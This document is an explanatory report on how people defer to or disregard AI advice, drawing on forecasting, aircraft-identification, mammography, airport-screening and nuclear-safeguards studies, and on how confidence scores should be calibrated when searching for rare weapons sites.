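People are less willing to defer to a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether their pay would depend on its future forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

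This finding is narrower than many later writers have assumed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had seen no forecasts either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. In their own experiments, they measured how far people moved toward advice. If an analyst puts the chance of a missile test at 40%, receives advice of 80% and settles on 50%, the analyst has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight on advice is 25%.

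In one of these experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received a second estimate of 163 pounds. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, as did 66% of those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

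Weapons analysts often resemble the participants who had seen no forecasts, because they seldom find out soon whether a model was right. The mistakes they do see are unrepresentative, since false alerts are discovered more often than missed depots. Analysts could therefore come to distrust the model's alerts while still trusting it when it flags nothing.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people.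 The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

This is weak evidence that professionals should listen more to machines. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was bad. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they happened, so professionals who ignored it were better off. The professionals also ignored advice from people as readily as advice from algorithms, which suggests that they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than especially distrustful of machines. Whether ignoring advice hurt their forecasts would depend on how good the model was.

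### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

In the largest experiment in a security setting, people had to identify aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. They did five untimed practice rounds and found out after each whether they were right.

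Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features partly or completely hidden. After answering, in most rounds they received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in training and chose at random whether its recommendation would be right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

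Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23% of the time. Their willingness to switch on an AI's advice rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. The study measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The decline is less certain than the rise because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

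Switching is also an unreliable sign of automation bias, because switching to a correct answer is a good decision. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are almost guessing lose little by taking even poor advice. The curve therefore shows who was willing to follow an AI without showing whether they were wrong to do so.

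### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human or an AI | 14% | 23% |
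| Switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice (share of all easier tasks with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice (share of easier tasks with wrong AI advice, after statistical controls) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting an AI's correct advice (share of all easier tasks with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The lower rate of switching does not by itself show better judgment, because the cadets were better at the task and so had more reason to keep their first answers. Suppose two people believe that an AI is right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own. One of them is right 52% of the time unaided, and the other 77%. The AI has a 79% chance of being right when it disagrees with the weaker person, but only a 54% chance when it disagrees with the stronger one. The stronger person should therefore be much less ready to switch,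 even though both trust the AI equally.

Skill probably doesn't explain the whole nine-percentage-point gap in switching between cadets and civilians. In the nine-country survey, each extra correct practice round was associated with at most about one percentage point less switching. But five rounds with two possible answers each are a crude measure of skill, so the true effect could be larger.

The cadets' responses to wrong advice are more informative. The researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. After adjusting for practice accuracy, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of the tasks where the AI was wrong, against 18.2% for civilians. The real difference may be larger, because participants could make this mistake only if their first answer was right,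 and the cadets, who were more accurate than the civilians, probably had more opportunities to make it.

The figures on correct advice are much harder to interpret. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that cadets and civilians rejected it at almost the same rate, about 45%, and concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the counts suggest that this figure includes people who already agreed with the advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier tasks, and about 44% of all their tasks came with AI advice, so they should have received advice on roughly 519 easier tasks. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include all of them. A cadet who answered "enemy", saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the experiment shows that cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians, but it doesn't show how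 either group treated good advice.

The cadets did take account of how thoroughly the AI had been tested. On a second measure of switching, which the paper does not define, they switched in 8.5% of cases when the AI had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response to information about reliability was sensible, and it would be valuable in an analyst who has to decide how far to trust a new image model.

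The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation little support, since background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once they had accounted for the other differences. Other explanations are possible. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of extra credit in a course, so they may have been unusually conscientious.

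Intelligence analysts may have the cadets' advantage on some tasks. An experienced imagery analyst who knows what a chemical depot looks like has good reason to resist a wrong label. But the participants had a guide that settled the easier cases, and an analyst deciding what four buildings in a closed country are for has no comparable guide. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

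### The Patriot and the USS Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system used to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Human failures also contributed, and the Army normally defaulted to the automated settings.

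In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. This counts as algorithm aversion only if the crew considered the system's output and set it aside because they distrusted it. People under attack may instead misread the output or never take it in.

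Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on automation bias, attribute the difference between the two cases to how the organizations ran their systems. The Army ran the Patriot in a way that favored the machine, while the Navy ran AEGIS in a way that favored the crew. On this view, an operator who seems to trust a machine may just be following procedure. This matters for intelligence agencies, where managers decide whether analysts see the model's label before or after the image, and how long they have to question it.

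Two disasters cannot show which policy is safer. They are famous because they went wrong, and there is no comparable record of the times a Patriot crew was right to trust the system or an AEGIS crew was right to overrule it. Analysts also usually have hours or days rather than minutes, so stress should distort their judgment less. Still, people were in charge of both systems, so both cases support Kahn's warning that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

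### Advice from language models

The aids in these experiments gave a label, a number or an instruction. A language model also gives reasons, in fluent, confident prose. This plausibly makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how skilled people use machine advice in a trivia tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems built on language models. On some questions, the players agreed on their own answer before seeing answers from two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score. They then gave a final answer. The teams with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone.

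Players abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. But when their first answer was wrong and one of the two AI teammates agreed with it, they failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this. The corresponding danger is that an analyst who already suspects a weapons program will consult two models and believe the one that agrees. The analyst would seem to be judging independently, but would have become more certain because of the model.

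The players also had to decide when to mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting it, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best, often after the AI had already lost points for the team. The players at least learned within minutes whether an answer was right, but weapons analysts seldom find out that quickly.

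The low rate of deference may not carry over to intelligence work. The AI systems were between 30% and 80% accurate and ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, people will check better models less. The order of work also differs. The trivia players and the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, but the imagery analyst in the invented case saw the model's box first. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may never form a separate view to compare with it.

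## What happens when software helps people search for rare targets?

The aircraft experiments tested how people respond to advice, but not whether they overlook what software leaves unmarked. Research on medical and airport screening covers both. Radiologists search breast X-rays (mammograms) for cancer, and airport screeners search X-rays of bags for weapons and explosives. Like them, imagery analysts looking for undeclared weapons sites go through many images, few of which contain a target, and a miss can lead to deaths.

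In these studies, search software often helped people find more targets overall but made them worse at finding the targets the software had missed. The size of both effects depended on who was searching, how often the software was wrong, and how managers divided the work between people and machine.

### Why people miss rare targets

Prevalence is the share of examined cases in which the target is present. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated baggage search and varied the prevalence. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

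The effect is partly a reasonable response to rarity. When targets are rare, a doubtful shape is more likely to be harmless, so a person trying to give as many correct answers as possible should demand stronger evidence before reporting it. But that is the wrong goal when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Other causes are lapses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes searchers who get used to answering "no" and start doing it too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

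It is hard to make people miss fewer rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was showing searchers bursts of images in which targets were common and telling them whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

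### The first mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was the first widely used software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms. Far more accurate systems have since replaced it, but researchers studied its users in unusual detail. One program, the R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in early evaluations. It also averaged two marks per case, so in a population where few women have cancer, nearly all its marks were false alarms.

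In a British trial, 50 trained readers examined 180 cases with and without this program, which made no significant difference on average. The trial included few cancers that the program had missed, only about 30% of the total, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, of which the program had missed 20. They showed these cases to 20 of the original readers without telling them that the program would do worse than before. The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests.

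To check whether the new cancers might have been harder to see, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same cases without the program. These readers found significantly more cancers than the aided readers, and the gap was widest for cancers the program had missed. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, but better qualifications are unlikely to explain the difference because the unaided group included fewer radiologists. The aided readers had been told to study each mammogram before looking at the program's marks. This evidently did not protect them enough, perhaps because they did not have to record a decision first.

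An intelligence agency could unintentionally recreate the conditions of this experiment by using its image model in a new country where depots looked different from those in the training pictures. The model would miss more depots, but analysts who had learned to trust it elsewhere might not notice.

Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reported a similar pattern in another CAD study. Doctors found 37.4% of the unmarked cancers when they worked without the software, but 30.1% when they used it. For marked cancers, the software made almost no difference (82.7% without it and 83.1% with it).

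Averaging the British trial's results also obscured differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, ranked the 50 readers by the share of cancers they recalled without CAD, minus the share of healthy women they recalled. For the 44 lower-ranked readers, CAD raised the detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. For the top six, it lowered the detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

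One possible reason the best readers suffered most is that they could find the hardest cancers unaided, so they had the most to lose when the program left those cancers unmarked. The finding is tentative, because it rests on six people and the researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing the data. Still, it is a reason to be wary when a trial reports that a tool had no effect on average. An agency would want to know whether the tool had hurt its best analysts on its hardest sites.

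American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms on a large scale before anyone had shown that it helped in ordinary practice. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. The best known of these studies are by Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015).

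### Wrong advice from newer systems

Specialists have continued to follow software's mistakes even as the software has improved. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment mentioned earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

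| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from bad advice, because nobody rated the mammograms without advice. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. BI-RADS also has several levels, so a wrong rating doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

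In a British experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpreted 60 cases alone, then did so again six weeks later with a commercial AI. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to these changes, but they are only about 6% and 4%, while detection fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the tumor and assumed it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. An imagery analyst could make the same mistake with an unmarked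 building.

In 14 healthy cases the AI wrongly marked something suspicious, yet surprisingly, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie describes one such mammogram that six of the ten readers had flagged on their own. Only two flagged it after seeing the AI's marks, which carried suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have pursued. That helped because the women were healthy, but a low score on a real depot could wrongly reassure an analyst.

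The test was small, every reader did the unaided round first, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in practice. The results therefore show what happens when the AI is wrong, but not whether using it is worthwhile.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's screening program, tested whether AI helps in normal practice. Half the women received standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

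Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared.

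| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This is strong evidence that AI can help people search for rare targets without more false alarms. The trial showed, as intended, that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. But the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a 12% cut, and AusDoc's headline overstates the result.

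The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but their detection also means that standard screening had been missing more cancers than its interval cases indicated.

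MASAI is consistent with the British experiment. The AI may well have led Swedish radiologists to overlook more of the cancers it missed, while helping them find so many others that the total detected still rose.

### Do people lose the skill to search alone?

Analysts who come to depend on software may do worse when it is unavailable or wrong. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

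A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no different from their first, so they had kept their original skill but not the improvement.

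The six experienced doctors' rates went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, which was not a significant change. But the trial's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, which is close to the Polish decline. Most of the doctors also used the AI for only one or two hundred examinations. Analysts who work with a model every day for years could lose more skill, and those who start their careers with one may never develop that skill.

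### Alarms at the airport

When software raises too many false alarms, people can start to ignore the true ones. At airports, explosives detection systems analyze X-rays of cabin bags and alert screeners to possible explosives. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), 122 airport screeners did a simulated version of this task with systems of varying reliability. Screeners acted on fewer of a system's alarms when a smaller share of them were right. One system gave false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were right. Screeners using it ignored about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to see.

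Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It resembles algorithm aversion, although a screener who discounts an unreliable alarm is partly right to do so. The mistake is to dismiss an alarm that would take only a few minutes to check. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are correct.

Weapons analysts may see a larger share of false alerts than the screeners did, because even an accurate model's alerts are mostly false when targets are very rare. If an image model searches a whole country for chemical depots, more than 70% of its alerts could easily be false. Its users might then ignore real depots that it had flagged.

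Airports also use software to add fake targets. Threat image projection inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see more targets and get feedback, as in the one remedy that worked for Wolfe's group, though the fake threats are much less frequent than the targets in those bursts. Supervisors also get a record of what each screener misses, which they could not get from real bombs because those are too rare.

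It is less clear how much this improves detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a related idea, inserting known cancers among the images, and found that this did no better than having two people screen each image. An intelligence agency could still use altered satellite images to learn how often its analysts overlook an unmarked depot, but it would have to keep the fictitious depots out of real reports.

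### Searching for nuclear facilities

The experiments closest to weapons intelligence come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They concern nuclear safeguards, the inspections and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) write in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that the IAEA is interested in using AI to review surveillance footage and monitor public sources.

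In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues first had online participants look for a letter T among similar shapes. Participants were right 79% of the time without help. Simulated software that boxed possible targets improved their results even when it was right only half the time, and more accurate software improved them further. But as the software's accuracy rose from 50% to 95%, participants answered faster and caught fewer of its mistakes.

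People were worst at finding targets the software had left unmarked, and often missed more than half of them. They can reject a false box by looking in one place, but they have to search the whole image to find an unmarked target, and that search seems less worthwhile the better the software is.

Participants then looked for the curved cooling towers found at many power plants, in photographs that also showed smokestacks, windmills and other towers. The software was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, novices did worse than without it, but a small group of nuclear fuel experts did no worse. This is more encouraging than the mammography results, perhaps because an expert can recognize a cooling tower at a glance, while a tumor can be ambiguous even to a specialist. Judging whether four unremarkable buildings hold chemical weapons is more like identifying a tumor, because the evidence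 can be ambiguous even to an expert.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting such software to flag more possible targets, because users dismiss false alarms more easily than they find unmarked targets. That makes sense only up to a point, because the airport experiment shows that users eventually start dismissing true alarms too. The best setting depends on how many alerts analysts can properly investigate.

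### Prompt, second reader or filter

Software can take part in a search in three main ways, which expose people to different errors.

| Workflow | What the software does | What people examine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Marks places that deserve attention | Every image, usually with the marks visible |
| Second reader | Gives its own judgment of each image | Every image, with a person settling disagreements |
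| Filter | Decides which images people will see | Only the images it passes on |

A missing mark discourages people from searching most directly when software prompts them by marking possible targets. Showing marks only on request may help. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compared automatic marks with a version that mammogram readers could consult about a place they had already noticed. The on-request version raised a measure of accuracy from 0.57 to 0.62, while automatic marks had no effect. But software used this way cannot draw attention to a place the reader has overlooked.

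A second reader catches a person's mistakes best when it works independently. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second human reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the system's thresholds. An agency that tested an image model only on archived pictures could easily miss such a difference.

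The order of reading also matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), either an AI or a radiologist read first, and a second radiologist saw the result before making the final decision. The final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because it raised more false alarms. The second radiologists' odds of correcting an equally wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so they were not especially deferential to it.

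The second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Across both kinds of first reader, they dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also had trouble with false alarms that closely resembled the target, correcting 63% of the AI's errors on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its errors on benign lumps. For an imagery analyst, the equivalent of a benign lump is a fertilizer store fenced like a weapons depot. If the model marks the store as a depot, a reviewer who sees the model's box first will not reliably catch the mistake.

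Filters save the most labor. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Having an AI pass only the high-risk examinations to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A filter might also counter the prevalence effect, because discarding 70% of the images but almost none of the targets would roughly triple the prevalence of targets in the remaining images.

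Filtering software can cause people to miss rare targets because nobody looks at what it discards. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* found that filtering eye scans reduced the detection of two of the three diseases tested. Making the filter more cautious recovered some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease but few of macular degeneration, even though doctors had many more scans to review. Several of the macular degeneration cases still missed looked unusual. A filter could likewise miss a weapons site that doesn't resemble any in its training images. Lowering the filter's threshold might add hundreds of warehouses to the review before it added that site.

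In MASAI, the AI both sorted mammograms and prompted radiologists, but every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist. The results therefore do not support letting an AI discard images that nobody has seen. Many agencies will be tempted to do this to cope with the volume of satellite pictures, and intelligence services already filter intercepted messages in much the same way.

Software can also be allowed to act on its own alarms. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* found that detection was better when the machine's alarm was final than when screeners could examine the image and overrule the alarm, though false alarms rose slightly. Airports can tolerate the extra false alarms because staff can open a bag and look inside. An intelligence agency could automatically order another satellite photograph after every alert, but the photograph often would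 not show what a building contains.

### How far the comparison with weapons intelligence holds

The findings about how people divide their attention are the most likely to apply to imagery analysts. Volunteers looking for letters and radiologists looking for tumors both missed more of the targets that software left unmarked, and imagery analysts probably would too. The overall benefit of AI in the MASAI trial is less likely to apply, because it depended on a well-tested system and a very large supply of similar images.

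Cancer screening also provides confirmed outcomes. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious lump is cancer, and a missed tumor often becomes apparent within a few years. Developers can use these results to train systems, and hospitals can use them to notice when one is getting worse. Weapons analysts seldom get such confirmation, and a model would have few confirmed chemical depots to learn from. If analysts' judgments are used as the correct answers in training, the model may learn their mistakes and then appear to confirm them.

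The other major difference is deliberate concealment. Smugglers and governments, unlike tumors, can adapt to the software that detects them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The airport figure comes from undercover tests in which investigators tried to get mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints, so it is a poor measure of screeners' everyday accuracy, but it suggests how much harder detection becomes when someone is trying to evade it.

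A government that learns which features an image model uses to detect depots can build its depot without the usual fence, or put that kind of fence around a fertilizer store as a decoy. The model's mistakes would then cluster at the sites that matter most. Analysts would get little warning of this from the model's good record on ordinary depots.

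## What does a model's confidence score mean?

In the invented case, the image model gave its box around the four buildings a score of 0.87. This means an 87% chance that the buildings are a chemical weapons depot only if the score is calibrated, and only for places like those in the calibration data. Where depots are much rarer, the same score could mean a chance below 10%, though an analyst could easily still read it as 87%.

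### From pixels to a score

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program that passes an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. At the end it produces one raw number, called a logit, for each label it can assign. A function called softmax turns the logits into scores. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

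score for label k = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here z is a logit, and the sum covers every label. With two labels, "depot" and "other", logits of 1.9 and 0 give "depot" a score of 6.69 ÷ 7.69, or 0.87.

The scores look like probabilities because softmax makes them positive and has them add up to 1. But it does this to any logits, including those of an untrained network. The only way to find out whether 87% of the buildings with this score are depots is to count how many of them are.

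Training tends to push scores too high. Developers adjust the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the score it gives to the correct label. The penalty is 0.14 for a score of 0.87 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by making the scores more extreme, even if the network gets no better at labeling new images.

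*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. One, a five-layer network of a 1998 design, had an average confidence score close to its accuracy, the share of photographs it labeled correctly. The other, with 110 layers, was more accurate, but its average score was far above its accuracy.

### How to measure and adjust calibration

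Researchers often check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group a model's predictions by score, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9, and plot each group's share of correct predictions against its average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

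ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 600 predictions with an average score of 0.95, and 85% of them are right. The second has 400 with an average score of 0.70, and 65% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the ECE was about 0.05 for the five-layer network and 0.17 for the 110-layer one.

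A low ECE can hide a large error in a small bin, and a weapons model's highest scores may fall in such a bin. A small sample can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If only ten sites with scores near 0.9 have known outcomes, seven or fewer of them would be depots about 7% of the time even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

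adjusted score for label k = exp(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the scores closer together. At T = 1.5, the logit of 1.9 becomes 1.27 and the score of 0.87 falls to 0.78. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on labeled images they kept out of training. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the model's accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found that this one adjustment cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

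Their method assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the images used to choose T. A search for secret weapons sites breaks that assumption in several ways.

### A score of 0.92 when depots are rare

Suppose developers calibrate a depot detector on test images, half of which show depots. Among test images that score 0.92, 92% show depots, so the odds are 0.92 ÷ 0.08, or 11.5 to 1. Since the test contained equal numbers of depots and other sites, an image of a depot is 11.5 times as likely to get this score as an image of another site.

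An agency then runs the detector over a country where 1% of the candidate sites are depots, so the odds that a site is a depot are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at an image. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by 11.5, the strength of the image evidence, which gives about 0.116. Converted back to a probability (0.116 ÷ 1.116), this is about 10%, although the detector still displays 0.92.

Counting sites gives the same answer. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.92 to 23% of depots and 2% of other sites. Among 10,000 sites, 100 are depots, and 23 of those depots get the score, along with 198 of the 9,900 other sites. So only 23 of the 221 sites with that score are depots.

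| Share of candidate sites that are depots | Chance that a site scoring 0.92 is a depot |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even an ideal classifier, perfectly calibrated on its original data, needs correction when prevalence changes. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found the same problem across 30 medical imaging tasks and recommends recalibrating for the prevalence where the software will be used.

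Nobody knows how many undeclared depots a country has, but statisticians can estimate their prevalence from a model's own output. If 2.21% of sites receive the score in the example above, the estimated prevalence is 1%. But suppose the true prevalence is 1% and the new country has more lookalikes, so that 2.5% of its ordinary sites get the score instead of 2%. The same calculation then gives 3.4%. In a simulation, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that such estimates got worse as a model's calibration got worse, though using them was still better than making no correction.

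The 1% starting point is also wrong for a site that analysts already have reason to suspect. If a reliable informant had named the complex before the satellite photographed it, the starting odds might be even, and 92% would be about right. The analyst could not then count the informant's report again as corroboration, because the starting odds already include it.

### A search for missile sites

The same arithmetic applied in a real search by University of Missouri researchers. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 101 Chinese air defense sites, then searched about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China containing 16 known sites. The network's average accuracy was 99.4% in testing, where a fifth of the images showed missile sites.

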